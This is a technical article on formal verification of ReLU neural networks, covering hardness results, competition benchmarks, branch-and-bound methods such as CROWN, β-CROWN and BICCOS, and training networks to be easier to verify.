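A verifier doesn't have to cut every interval, and a good one picks the cuts that help most. But each cut also helps less as k grows. In the layer of 40 neurons, halving one feature's interval lowers r by 0.025, which is 5% of r with ten features and 0.6% with 80. The cut also shifts the centre values by 0.025, up in one half and down in the other. With many features, a verifier may have to make many successive cuts before even one neuron becomes stable.

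Verifiers therefore often split inputs when k, the number of perturbed features, is small, and split unstable neurons by fixing them to on or off when k is large. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, splits inputs on smaller networks and problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, according to its developers in the report by Ladner and colleagues. Another entrant, CORA, splits both at once. Splitting neurons avoids the 2ᵏ boxes, but the verifier must then handle all the neurons that the extra features made unstable.

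### Can a better algorithm keep k out of the exponent?

A cleverer method than listing every region might be much faster. Some hard problems are fixed-parameter tractable, meaning that an algorithm can solve them in time equal to a factor that depends only on k, multiplied by a fixed power of the problem's size. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, an algorithm that takes 2ᵏ·n² steps needs about a billion, while one that takes nᵏ steps needs 10³⁰. If verification were fixed-parameter tractable, exact proofs for a handful of features might be feasible even in very wide networks.

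Whether verification is fixed-parameter tractable was an open question posed at a learning theory conference in 2025. Froese and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, it is not, even for networks with one hidden layer.

The older translation from 3-SAT uses too many inputs to show that each additional perturbed feature makes verification harder. The new proof starts from a problem that is hard even when the number of inputs is small. Given a graph whose vertices have k different colours, the problem is to decide whether one vertex of each colour can be picked so that every two share an edge, forming a clique. The network has one input per colour, however many vertices the graph contains, and each input's value determines which vertex of that colour is picked.

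The network also has to check the edges. It does this by adding two inputs together, so the sum must identify both vertices. The proof therefore numbers the vertices using a Sidon set, a set of numbers in which every pair has a different sum. Consecutive numbers would not work, because 1 + 4 equals 2 + 3. With three colours and two vertices of each, the red vertices could be 1 and 2, the green ones 4 and 8, and the blue ones 13 and 21. The inputs 2, 4 and 21 then give the sums 6, 23 and 25, and no other pair of vertices has any of these sums.

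If the graph contains a clique with one vertex of each of the k colours, the network's largest possible output is k + k(k − 1)/2, which is one point per colour and one per pair of colours. If not, the output is always at least 1 lower. With three colours, a verifier that proves the output never reaches 6 therefore also proves that no such clique exists.

The best-known assumption here is the exponential time hypothesis, which states that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. If it is true, the exponent of n in the time needed to find a clique must grow in proportion to k, and the translation extends this result to verification. In this sense listing all the regions is essentially optimal, but the theorem does not fix the constant of proportionality. A method that takes n to the power k/10 steps would be compatible with the theorem, and for n = 1,000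 and k = 10 it would take 1,000 steps instead of 10³⁰.

Froese and colleagues state the theorem for unbounded inputs, while most verification queries restrict inputs to a box. This makes little difference to the argument. A clique shows up at inputs equal to its vertex numbers, so a box that contains those numbers is enough.

Depth also makes verification harder. Complexity theorists group problems that are probably not fixed-parameter tractable into classes W[1], W[2] and so on, each believed to be larger than the one before. Verifying networks with L hidden layers is at least as hard as every problem in W[L]. If the number of layers is unlimited, verification is NP-hard even with a single input.

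Perturbing a single input feature can produce many activation patterns, as a small example shows. Let x lie between 0 and 1, and let a layer compute 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½). The output rises from 0 to 1 at x = ½ and then falls back to 0, so the layer folds the interval in half. A second copy of the layer folds the result again. Ten copies in sequence contain only 20 ReLUs, ten of which are unstable, but they divide the interval into 1,024 linear pieces. The unstable neurons take on all 2¹⁰ combinations of active and inactive states.

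Estimating the network's maximum output to within any constant factor is just as hard in the worst case. So is computing the exact Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change in its input. Deciding whether two different inputs ever produce the same output is easier for networks with one hidden layer, and an algorithm can do this in time (k + 1)ᵏ multiplied by a fixed power of n. Froese and colleagues show that this advantage disappears in deeper networks.

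### What the worst case leaves out

These counts and theorems describe the hardest networks of a given size, and a search may visit only a tiny fraction of the regions. For one of the harder ACAS Xu properties, Reluplex made 37,000 splits per proof, while the upper limit on the number of regions is about 2 × 10³⁸. A single bound can show that the margin is positive in every region of a box. If the intervals are narrow and the margin at x₀ is large, one such bound may settle the query, whatever k is.

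Perturbing more features can make a query easier, because a larger perturbation set is more likely to contain a counterexample, and a counterexample can be quick to find. For the breast cancer classifier, the verifier found a counterexample after one more feature was added to the query that had timed out. The slowest queries tend to be those where the property holds by a small margin or fails only in a small region of the perturbation set.

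The width of the intervals matters at least as much as their number, as Reluplex showed by testing progressively wider intervals on the same five features.

Some methods also store extra numbers for every perturbed feature, so they need more memory as k grows. If the k features that may change are not fixed in advance, the verifier has to cover every possible choice of them.

### Results on queries with different k

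The clearest experiment would take one network and one input, keep ε fixed, and add perturbed features one at a time. Some of the competition's benchmarks come close to this, but other variables usually change along with k.

One benchmark uses VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its 18 queries range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values (224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each). Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the winner, proved all 18. Vibecheck, the runner-up, proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. Five more entrants signed up for the benchmark but do not appear in its results, which omit any tool that timed out on every query.

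A k of 150,000 evidently does not prevent verification by itself. One reason is that VGG16 is convolutional, so each first-layer neuron takes input from only a three-by-three patch of pixels, or 27 values. Its r stops growing once all 27 may change, and perturbing more pixels affects only other neurons. Perturbing one pixel affects at most 576 of the roughly 3.2 million ReLUs in the first layer, while perturbing all pixels affects every one. The other likely reason is that the intervals are narrow enough for bounds to settle the queries with little or no splitting.

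The VGG16 results do not show how running time grows with k. The competition lists running times by query number rather than by k, so it is unclear whether the queries that three of the tools missed were the ones with the most perturbed pixels. The queries also use different images and randomly chosen pixels.

Another benchmark, from the aerospace company Collins, has a smaller range of k. Its three convolutional networks estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical component from a series of sensor readings. In the robustness queries, between 2 and 16 readings may change by 5% to 40%. Other queries test whether the estimate moves in the right direction when readings shift, or whether it stays within an expected range. Seven tools settled all 62 queries, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples, and one of them, nnenum, ran without a graphics processor. At this size, 16 perturbed features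 are clearly manageable. But because all seven tools settled every query, the totals don't show whether 16 features took more work than two. The queries also differ in how far the readings may change and in the type of property tested.

In *Case Study*, Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024) verified malware detectors that read 2,381 features of a program, including file sizes, byte counts and yes-or-no facts such as whether the file has a debug section. Changing a yes-or-no feature by a small fraction gives a value that no real program can have, so they perturbed only some features, chosen by type. Testing 100 programs with four types and three values of ε required 1,200 queries.

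The feature types differ greatly in size. Five features are continuous, 16 concern memory, and 1,531 are hashed counts, the largest type. After preprocessing, the continuous features run from −0.1 to about 305 and the yes-or-no features from −2.1 to 0.5, so the same ε is a tiny change for the first type and a large one for the second. Comparing types therefore mixes the effect of k, the number of perturbed features, with the effect of ε's size relative to each feature's range.

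The networks in this study were also too small for k to matter much. One had no hidden layer, so it is linear and interval arithmetic gives the exact answer. The others had a single hidden layer of 4 or 16 neurons. With 16 ReLUs, there are at most 6,885 regions when five features may change and 65,536 when 16 may change. Perturbing 1,531 features instead of 16 can make more of the neurons unstable, but no query can require more than 65,536 cases. Robinette and colleagues ran one of their two verifiers, NNV, in an incomplete mode that tries 500 random inputs and then two increasingly precise relaxations, so an "unknown" from NNV would not mean that an exact search had failed.

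A comparison across benchmarks shows that k can be misleading when the width changes too. SuperSimple, a competition entrant, searches for counterexamples and then tries to prove the property by bound propagation, without splitting. It serves as a baseline for how far simple methods get. In each benchmark below, at least one tool settled every query, so the number of true properties is known.

| Benchmark | Features that may change | True properties | Proved by SuperSimple |
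|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of controllers (cersyve) | 2 to 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing (LinearizeNN) | 4 | 59 | 14 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 139 | 54 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 30 | 418 | 161 |
| Malware classification (MalBeWare) | about 4,000 | 121 | 120 |

SuperSimple did best where the most features could change, but this doesn't mean that extra features make proofs easier. The benchmarks also differ in how wide their intervals are and which queries their designers kept. The cersyve queries cover every state that the controlled system can be in, and the taxiing queries let two of their four inputs range from −0.8 to 0.8. When thousands of features can change, a classifier is usually robust only within narrow intervals, so benchmark designers choose narrow ones. SuperSimple proved nothing in two benchmarks of colour photographs, partly because their designers had removed queries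 that simple bound propagation could already prove.

Verifiers can fail even on networks with just two inputs. In the TLL Verify Bench benchmark, both inputs range from −2 to 2, and the networks have between 17,000 and 67 million parameters. PyRAT proved all 20 of the true properties, each in under 20 seconds. NNV proved eight, taking between 37 and 562 seconds each, and nnenum proved three. The gap probably comes from how the tools split the problem. PyRAT splits the inputs, which suits this benchmark because halving both intervals makes only four boxes. NNV and nnenum follow sets of values through the network layer by layer, and for an exact answer they have to divide these sets wherever a neuron is unstable.

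Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen designed a benchmark, Relusplitter, that separates the effect of unstable neurons from that of k. Their program rewrites the network in an existing query so that it computes exactly the same function but has more unstable neurons. The perturbation set, the property and the number of features stay the same, but the property becomes harder to verify. The rewritten queries get three times the original time limit. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 queries in the benchmark, which include some of the originals. NeuralSAT proved 84 of the 96 true properties, and PyRAT proved 70.

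## Branch and bound with fast bounds, from 2018

The strongest exact verifiers now use branch and bound. They compute a quick lower bound on the margin, and if it is too low to prove the property, they split the problem in two and repeat this on each part. Rudy Bunel and colleagues showed in 2018 that several earlier exact verifiers, including Reluplex, already worked this way and differed mainly in how they computed bounds and chose splits. Much of the progress since then has come from computing the bounds faster.

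### The search loop

A branch-and-bound verifier keeps a list of subproblems, which at first contains only the original query. It then repeats these steps:

1. Take a subproblem from the list and compute a lower bound on its margin.
2. If the bound is above zero, drop the subproblem, because the property holds everywhere in it.
3. If not, run the network on an input that seems likely to break the property. If the input does break it, report the counterexample and stop.
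4. If it doesn't, split the subproblem in two and put both parts on the list.

The property is proved when the list of unresolved subproblems is empty. Each split either divides an input interval or fixes an unstable neuron to on or off. With neuron splits, the search depth can't exceed the number of unstable neurons, because the network is linear on each subproblem once they are all fixed.

The subproblems form a tree with the original query at its root. Each extra level of splits can double the number of subproblems, so a verifier that is twice as fast can search about one more level in the same time, and one that is a thousand times as fast can search about ten more. Levels are therefore a useful unit for comparing improvements.

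### How CROWN computes a bound

CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input z lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, its output h satisfies

αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line is the top side of the triangle from the MILP encoding. The lower line stands in for the triangle's other two sides.

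CROWN then works backwards from the output:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, plus a constant.
2. Replace each output h with a line that can only make the sum smaller. This is the lower line if the weight of h is positive and the upper line if it is negative. A stable neuron needs no relaxation, because its output is exactly z or exactly 0.
3. Replace each z with its own weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and collect the terms.
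4. Repeat until only input features are left.

The result is a linear function a·x + c that never exceeds the margin. On a box around x₀ in which every feature may move by ε, its minimum is a·x₀ + c − ε Σ|aᵢ|. Terms that depend on the same feature can cancel before CROWN takes this minimum, whereas they can't in interval arithmetic. CROWN computes the limits l and u the same way, treating each neuron's input as the output.

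*Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) includes a small example network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and two ReLUs, h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The sum h₁ + h₂ always equals the larger input. Proving that this sum stays below 1.1 means showing that the margin m = 1.1 − h₁ − h₂ is always positive. The true minimum of m is 0.1.

The first ReLU is always on, so h₁ = x₁. The second is unstable, with z₂ = x₂ − x₁ between −1 and 1. Its weight in the margin is negative, so CROWN uses the upper line, (z₂ + 1)/2:

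m ≥ 1.1 − x₁ − (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 0.6 − 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂

The minimum of this function is −0.4, at x₁ = x₂ = 1, so the root bound doesn't prove the property. The network's actual margin at that input is 0.1, so the input isn't a counterexample. The verifier therefore splits the second neuron.

| Subproblem | Value used for h₂ | Bound on the margin | Minimum over the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original query | (z₂ + 1)/2 | 0.6 − 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | −0.4 |
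| Second ReLU on | z₂ | 1.1 − x₂ | 0.1 |
| Second ReLU off | 0 | 1.1 − x₁ | 0.1 |

Both halves have positive bounds, which completes the proof.

### Optimised slopes and split constraints

CROWN sets each slope α by a simple fixed rule. In 2021 Kaidi Xu and colleagues tuned the slopes instead, a method now called α-CROWN. The slope matters, for example, when the margin is m = 0.1 − z + 2·ReLU(z) with z between −1 and 1, which equals 0.1 + |z|. A slope of 0 gives the bound 0.1 − z, and a slope of 1 gives 0.1 + z, both of which can fall to −0.9. With a slope of ½ the terms in z cancel, and the bound is exactly 0.1. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can improve the slopes by gradient ascent and stop at any point without risking a false proof.

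CROWN also doesn't fully enforce neuron splits. After fixing a ReLU to on, it replaces the ReLU's output with z but still minimises over the whole box, including inputs where z is negative. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solved this with Lagrange multipliers, a standard way of moving a constraint into the function being minimised.

Suppose that one branch requires x₂ − x₁ ≥ 0, and that bound propagation through a larger network gives m ≥ 0.2 + 2x₂ − x₁, with both inputs between 0 and 1. The minimum of this bound over the box is −0.8, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, but that point violates the branch's condition. The verifier may subtract β(x₂ − x₁) from the bound for any β ≥ 0, because this quantity is never negative in the branch and subtracting it can only lower the bound there. With β = 1, the bound becomes 0.2 + x₂, which is at least 0.2 over the whole box.

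The multipliers also let the verifier detect branches that contain no inputs. In the network worked through by hand at the start, z₁ = z₂ + 1, so no input can turn the first ReLU off and the second one on. For this branch, the verifier adds βz₁ and subtracts βz₂, which together raise the bound by β. Since β has no upper limit, the verifier can increase it until the bound passes zero, and then drop the branch.

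Wang and colleagues show that β-CROWN, with the limits of the hidden neurons held fixed, solves a problem equivalent to the linear programme that earlier verifiers solved for each subproblem. It can give tighter bounds than the linear programme if it also tunes those limits. Tuning them for every subproblem takes too long in practice, so most implementations compute them once at the root and tune only the final bound.

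### Thousands of subproblems at once

A linear programming solver usually runs on an ordinary processor and takes many small steps, each depending on the one before. CROWN's backward pass consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) do very quickly. All subproblems of a query share the same weights and differ only in their limits, slopes and multipliers, so a GPU can stack thousands of them and bound them all in one pass.

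On a standard set of queries about small colour photographs, β-CROWN was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programmes, enough to search about ten more levels of splits in the same time. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) report that α,β-CROWN processed 142 million subproblems in 115 seconds on a benchmark of neural controllers, or more than a million per second. Reluplex made about four splits per second in its hardest group of ACAS Xu proofs. The networks and hardware were different, but that can't explain most of a gap this large.

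### Splitting inputs or neurons

Splitting an input interval helps less as more features can change, so verifiers tend to split inputs when only a few features can change and split neurons when many can. Splitting a neuron removes all of that neuron's relaxation error but may do little to reduce the error of other neurons.

Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, tested Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. They compared ordinary Marabou on one processor core with versions that divided each query by inputs or by neurons on eight cores. Each query had a one-hour limit.

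| Queries | Inputs | Total | Solved on one core | Eight cores, input splits | Eight cores, neuron splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 180 | 141 | 175 | 170 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 128 or 2,048 | 200 | 175 | 144 | 181 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 300 | 151 | 97 | 203 |

Input splits were slightly better for ACAS Xu and much worse for images. On both image benchmarks, eight cores with input splits solved fewer queries than a single core without them, probably because most of the subproblems were nearly as hard as the original query.

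Input splits can also fail with very few inputs. Hjort and Rezine use their two-input network with a stricter property, that the larger input never exceeds 1. Splitting the second neuron still proves this immediately, because each half then has an upper bound of exactly 1. Splitting the two input intervals never finishes, because however many times the verifier halves them, a small square remains in the corner where both inputs are close to 1. If the square has side length s, the second ReLU is still unstable there, and the upper bound is 1 + s/2.

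The second ReLU switches along the diagonal x₁ = x₂, but ordinary input splits run parallel to the axes. Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, can cut the input space along any hyperplane. It picks an unstable neuron, takes the linear bounds on the neuron's input, and cuts where one of these bounds equals zero. In the example, this cut is exactly the diagonal. For neurons in deeper layers, the lower and upper bounds usually differ, so a third subproblem in which the neuron is still unstable may remain between the two cuts.

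Bound propagation works on boxes, so DCut changes the coordinates to make the cut parallel to an axis. It then finds the smallest box in the new coordinates that contains the subproblem, runs bound propagation in both the old and the new coordinates, and keeps the tighter bounds.

Hjort and Rezine compared DCut on ACAS Xu with ReluVal, a 2018 verifier that halves one input interval at a time. DCut needed fewer subproblems in 93.5% of the instances, and in one case it needed 64 where ReluVal needed 33,000. But it was faster in only 11.6%, because it solves linear programmes to find the new box after each cut. Its search may also fail to terminate on some queries, so DCut is not strictly an exact verifier. The drop in subproblems suggests that diagonal cuts can make the search tree shallower, but each cut would have to be much faster for the method to compete with GPU methods.

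### The limit on single-neuron relaxations

Tuning α cannot improve the root bound of −0.4 in the example. The second neuron has a negative weight, so CROWN uses the upper line, which l and u determine completely. Solving a linear programme with the full triangle doesn't help either. The triangle allows h₂ = 0.5 at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where the true value is 0, so the margin is again −0.4.

The triangle is the smallest convex shape that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. Any convex method that relaxes each neuron separately, using only its own input, therefore can't give tighter bounds than the triangle. Hadi Salman and colleagues called this the convex relaxation barrier in 2019. Splitting gets past it by narrowing the range between l and u, which shrinks the triangles.

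Instead of splitting, a verifier can also get past the barrier by adding constraints that link several neurons. In the example, h₁ + h₂ can never exceed 1, because h₁ is x₁ and h₂ is either 0 or x₂ − x₁. Adding this constraint raises the root bound to 0.1, which proves the property. The constraint here is almost the same as the property, but in larger networks a verifier can use constraints on groups of hidden neurons.

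Finding good constraints takes time. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, consider sums in which each neuron in a group has weight −1, 0 or 1 and at least two weights are non-zero. A group of d neurons has 3ᵈ − 2d − 1 such sums, which is 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. For each sum, their method bounds the largest possible value under every on-off combination of the group and keeps the loosest result, so the constraint holds in all cases. To limit the work, they do this only before the search starts, and only for two or three neurons in one layer. They choose the neurons using a score adapted from a rule for choosing splits.

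They tested the method in Marabou on 344 robustness queries about small digit classifiers, with a limit of almost four hours per query. The baseline used DeepPoly, a single-neuron method similar to CROWN, and solved 202 queries. Adding constraints for a few neurons raised this to 301. A version that added them for nearly all unstable neurons solved only 94, because it often used up its time computing constraints. Tighter bounds at the root can reduce the exponent for a particular query, since each neuron proved stable removes a possible level from the tree. The main results give the number of solved queries and the running times, but not how many levels the method saved.

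### Cutting planes and conflict clauses

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear constraint that excludes false solutions of the relaxation without excluding any real counterexample. GCP-CROWN, from 2022, took cuts from a MILP solver and added them to bound propagation using additional multipliers. This worked well on small networks, but on large ones the MILP solver may not find any cuts before time runs out.

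Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, avoid the MILP solver by deriving cuts from the search itself. Their method is called BICCOS. As in the MILP encoding, let a be 1 if a neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Suppose that the verifier has proved the subproblem in which neurons 1 and 3 are both off. Any remaining counterexample must then satisfy

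a₁ + a₃ ≥ 1

In general, if the proved subproblem fixes p neurons on and some others off, the sum of a over the on neurons minus the sum over the off neurons is at most p − 1. Because a can be fractional in the relaxation, the cut can also rule out combinations such as a₁ = a₃ = 0.4.

By itself, such a cut adds nothing to the tree that produced it, because every other subproblem in that tree already fixes at least one of these neurons the other way. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the cut by dropping neurons that are unnecessary for the proof. If turning neuron 3 off is enough to prove the property, the cut becomes a₃ ≥ 1, and the verifier can treat neuron 3 as on everywhere else. BICCOS also grows several shallow trees with different splits before the main search, because a cut from one tree can add information to another.

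NeuralSAT applies a similar idea from SAT solvers, which solve true-or-false formulas such as 3-SAT. When it closes a branch, it can record a conflict clause, such as "neuron 1 is on or neuron 3 is on". If the search later turns neuron 1 off in another branch, the clause forces neuron 3 on without a split. A clause takes effect only when all but one of its neurons are fixed, whereas a cut can tighten the relaxation earlier. Cuts and clauses with few neurons can both remove whole branches, so they reduce the exponent on a favourable query.

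The comparison by Zhou and colleagues in *Clip-and-Verify* shows how much the cuts help. The table gives the percentage of test images on which each method proved the network robust. The last column gives an upper limit for any method.

| Network | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier (CNN-A-Adv) | 71.0 | 71.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
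| Small photo classifier (CNN-B-Adv) | 47.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-100 networks | 59.5 | – | 60.5 | 65.5 | 84.0 |
| TinyImageNet network | 67.5 | – | 69.0 | 72.0 | 78.5 |

On the small digit classifier, BICCOS proved nearly everything that could be proved. It improved on β-CROWN's results by only 1 to 1.5 percentage points on the larger networks in the last two rows, for which there are no GCP-CROWN results.

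### Clipping, and fewer subproblems that take longer

Clip-and-Verify reuses linear bounds that the verifier has already computed. The root bound in the example was 0.6 − 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. The property holds wherever this bound is positive, so a counterexample could exist only where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.2. Neither input exceeds 1, so both must be at least 0.2, and the verifier can shrink each input's range from [0, 1] to [0.2, 1].

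On the smaller box, the ReLU's limits are tighter and the new bound is 0.7 − 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, so the box can be clipped again, to [0.4, 1]. Further rounds shrink it to [0.6, 1], then [0.8, 1], and finally the single point (1, 1), where the margin is 0.1. In this example, clipping alone proves the property. In a real search, the tool alternates between clipping and splitting, and it can also use the conditions from neuron splits as constraints.

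Zhou and colleagues offer two versions. Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box, as in the example, using a short formula for each input. Complete clipping uses the constraints to tighten the limits of individual neurons directly, which is more accurate but slower. It is still faster than a linear programming solver. In one test it took 0.0028 seconds per round, while the commercial solver Gurobi, limited to ten steps, took 2.47 seconds to reach similar accuracy.

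The next table shows the number of subproblems and total time on three benchmarks that use input splits. The relaxed version here clips after each split.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of controllers (lsnc) | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
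| Networks in computer systems (nn4sys) | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

On the controllers, complete clipping cut the number of subproblems by 96% but the running time by only 27%, because each remaining subproblem took about 20 times as long. On nn4sys, it halved the number of subproblems but made the run 80% slower. The number of subproblems is therefore a poor measure of speed unless the time per subproblem stays about the same.

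Complete clipping is most useful on very hard queries. Zhou and colleagues also tried to prove the stability of a neural controller for a simulated drone, with a three-day limit. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN timed out. Relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours with 2.6 billion subproblems, and complete clipping in 22 hours with 1.1 billion. On a version covering a larger range of states, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours. A reduction from 142.3 million subproblems to 5.3 million is equivalent to removing almost five levels of splits, but even with complete clipping, the search still examined more than a billion subproblems for the drone.

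### Choosing better splits

Most neuron-splitting verifiers choose splits with BaBSR or filtered smart branching (FSB). BaBSR uses a quick formula to estimate how much each split would raise the bound. FSB takes the best few candidates from BaBSR, computes the bounds each would produce, and picks the one with the largest improvement.

In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulate two successive splits instead of one. This takes a lot of computation, so in α,β-CROWN they do it only for 15 candidate neurons and only in the first five rounds of the search, where a bad choice affects the most subproblems. They then switch back to FSB. In Marabou, their score is also higher for balanced splits. A split that stabilises five neurons in each half scores about 2.3, compared with 0.8 for one that stabilises nine in one half and one in the other.

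Among queries that needed branch and bound, lookahead made α,β-CROWN 15% to 24% faster on average than FSB, depending on the network, and solved 413 queries instead of 411. This constant-factor gain is equivalent to less than half a level. In Marabou, the effect was larger but varied more. The number of solved queries rose from 30 to 47 on one benchmark but barely changed on several digit classifiers. Lookahead reduced the time for one hard query from 538 seconds to 66 but increased the time for an easy one from 0.2 seconds to 2.5.

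Another approach uses the point where a bound fails to choose which neuron to split. In the running example, the root bound was lowest at x₁ = x₂ = 1, which was not a real counterexample. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, look for the neuron whose relaxation error contributes most at such a point, which may not be the neuron with the widest range. Suppose one neuron's input ranges from −2 to 18 and another's from −4 to 4. If their inputs at the failing point are 8 and 0, the upper lines overstate their outputs by 1 and 2, so splitting the narrower neuron removes more error. The rule excludes errors from the lower line because α-CROWN can reduce these by tuning the slope.

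Li and colleagues built the rule into α,β-CROWN and compared it with BaBSR and FSB. The table lists average branch counts and times.

| Network | BaBSR | Counterexample-guided | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699, 9.8 s | 8, 7.1 s | 6, 10.3 s |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533, 25.2 s | 52,884, 30.9 s | 19,768, 19.6 s |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474, 40.7 s | 48,757, 29.4 s | 34,936, 26.1 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911, 8.5 s | 996, 9.6 s | 651, 8.4 s |

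The new rule beats BaBSR on two networks and loses on the other two. FSB needs the fewest branches on all four and is the fastest on three. Most queries on these networks need very few branches, so a few hard queries dominate the averages. The drop from 1,699 branches to 8 suggests that the rule can cut several levels from some trees, but the mixed averages don't show a reliable reduction in the exponent.

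### Skipping levels of the tree

Along any path down the tree, the bound tends to rise with each split until it becomes positive. An ordinary search computes a bound at every step. BMiner, the tool presented in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), estimates where the bound will become positive and skips to that depth. If the bound was −1.0 at the root and −0.8 after two splits, a straight line through those values reaches zero after ten splits, so BMiner next checks the subproblem at depth ten. If the estimate is wrong, BMiner corrects it and searches nearby. It must still prove all the side branches it passed.

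The bounds in α,β-CROWN don't always rise, because the tool retunes its slopes after each split. On four of the five test networks, at least 97% of the paths had bounds that never fell, compared with only 72% on the fifth. A bad guess slows verification but can't produce a false proof.

Ren and colleagues ran 500 queries on a machine with eight processor cores, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. BMiner took 17% to 29% less time on average than α,β-CROWN, depending on the network. In the best case it took 45% less time, and in the worst it took 17% more. It settled 385 queries, compared with 371 for α,β-CROWN.

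This method can save only a constant factor. A binary tree with N end points has N − 1 branching points, and a proof needs a positive bound at every end point. For a given tree, skipping all the branching points would save at most about half of the bound computations, equivalent to one level of the tree. The saving may be different on a GPU, which can bound thousands of subproblems at once.

### Sharing the search among processors

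Branch and bound seems ideal for parallel computing because different processors can work on different subproblems without exchanging much information. Wu and colleagues' method in Marabou first divides a query into one part per processor and gives each part a time limit. If a part times out, the method divides it into four and gives each new part 1.5 times the previous limit. They show that fewer than a quarter of the runs in a complete proof can time out.

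The speedup from parallel processing depends heavily on how evenly the method divides the work. Two processors need 300 seconds to finish parts that take 10 and 300 seconds, but only 160 seconds if the same total work is split into parts of 150 and 160 seconds. In the experiment described above, moving from one core to eight with neuron splits increased the number of solved digit queries by only about a third, from 151 to 203.

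Wu and colleagues also ran five hard ACAS Xu proofs with input splits on up to 1,000 cloud processors. The average time fell steadily up to a little over 100 processors and then levelled off. By that point the runs took only a few minutes, so harder queries might benefit from more processors. But in the worst case each additional neuron to split doubles the work, so even with perfect scaling, 100 processors would offset fewer than seven more neurons and 1,000 would offset about ten.

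## Changing the network, the perturbation set or the guarantee, from 2018

Faster searches and more processors raise the limit by only a few neurons, so many researchers since 2018 have made the problem easier, with a tradeoff in each case. They train networks that are easier to verify, perturb a few parameters instead of thousands of pixels, split the network into parts, or accept a guarantee weaker than a proof.

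### Training for stable neurons

In 2018 Kai Xiao and colleagues added a penalty for unstable neurons to the training loss. For a neuron whose input lies between l and u over the perturbation set, the penalty is

−tanh(1 + l·u)

The product l·u is negative exactly when the neuron is unstable. Limits of −2 and 2 give a penalty of about 0.995, while limits of 0.5 and 2.5 give about −0.978. Training minimises the usual classification loss on adversarial examples plus a small multiple of the summed penalties. A count of unstable neurons would not work as a penalty, because it changes in jumps and its gradient is zero wherever it is defined.

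Xiao and colleagues also pushed weights towards zero and pruned (deleted) the smallest ones. Every deleted weight narrows the range of a neuron's input. Sparse weights alone made some previously intractable queries solvable. The stability penalty then made verification another 4 to 13 times faster, about the same speedup as removing two to four levels of splits.

Sven Gowal and colleagues, also in 2018, trained on the bounds themselves. Interval arithmetic gives a range for every class score, and the worst case combines the lower limit for the correct class with the upper limits for all the others. Their loss is

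κ · loss(ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) · loss(worst-case scores)

where κ starts at 1 and falls during training. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 2.5 for "cat" and 1.5 for "dog", with ranges of [1, 4] and [0, 3]. The ordinary loss is ln(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.31. The worst-case scores are 1 and 3, so the second loss is ln(1 + e²), or 2.13. Training can lower that second number only by narrowing the ranges or moving them apart. Narrow ranges need small weights, and a neuron with a narrow range is less likely to straddle zero. The effect can be large. In the MIPVerify experiments, training on a provable bound left a digit classifier with less than a quarter as many unstable neurons as training on adversarial examples did.

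Interval bounds overstate the worst case, so a network trained on them alone gives up more accuracy than it needs to. MTL-IBP, which Alessandro De Palma and colleagues introduced in 2023, mixes them with a loss that errs in the other direction:

(1 − α) · loss(adversarial example) + α · loss(worst-case scores)

An adversarial example is one bad input that a search found, so its loss cannot exceed the worst-case loss. The true worst-case loss lies between the two terms, and α sets how much weight training gives the provable one. If the adversarial loss in the cat example is 0.47, α = 0.1 gives a total of 0.64.

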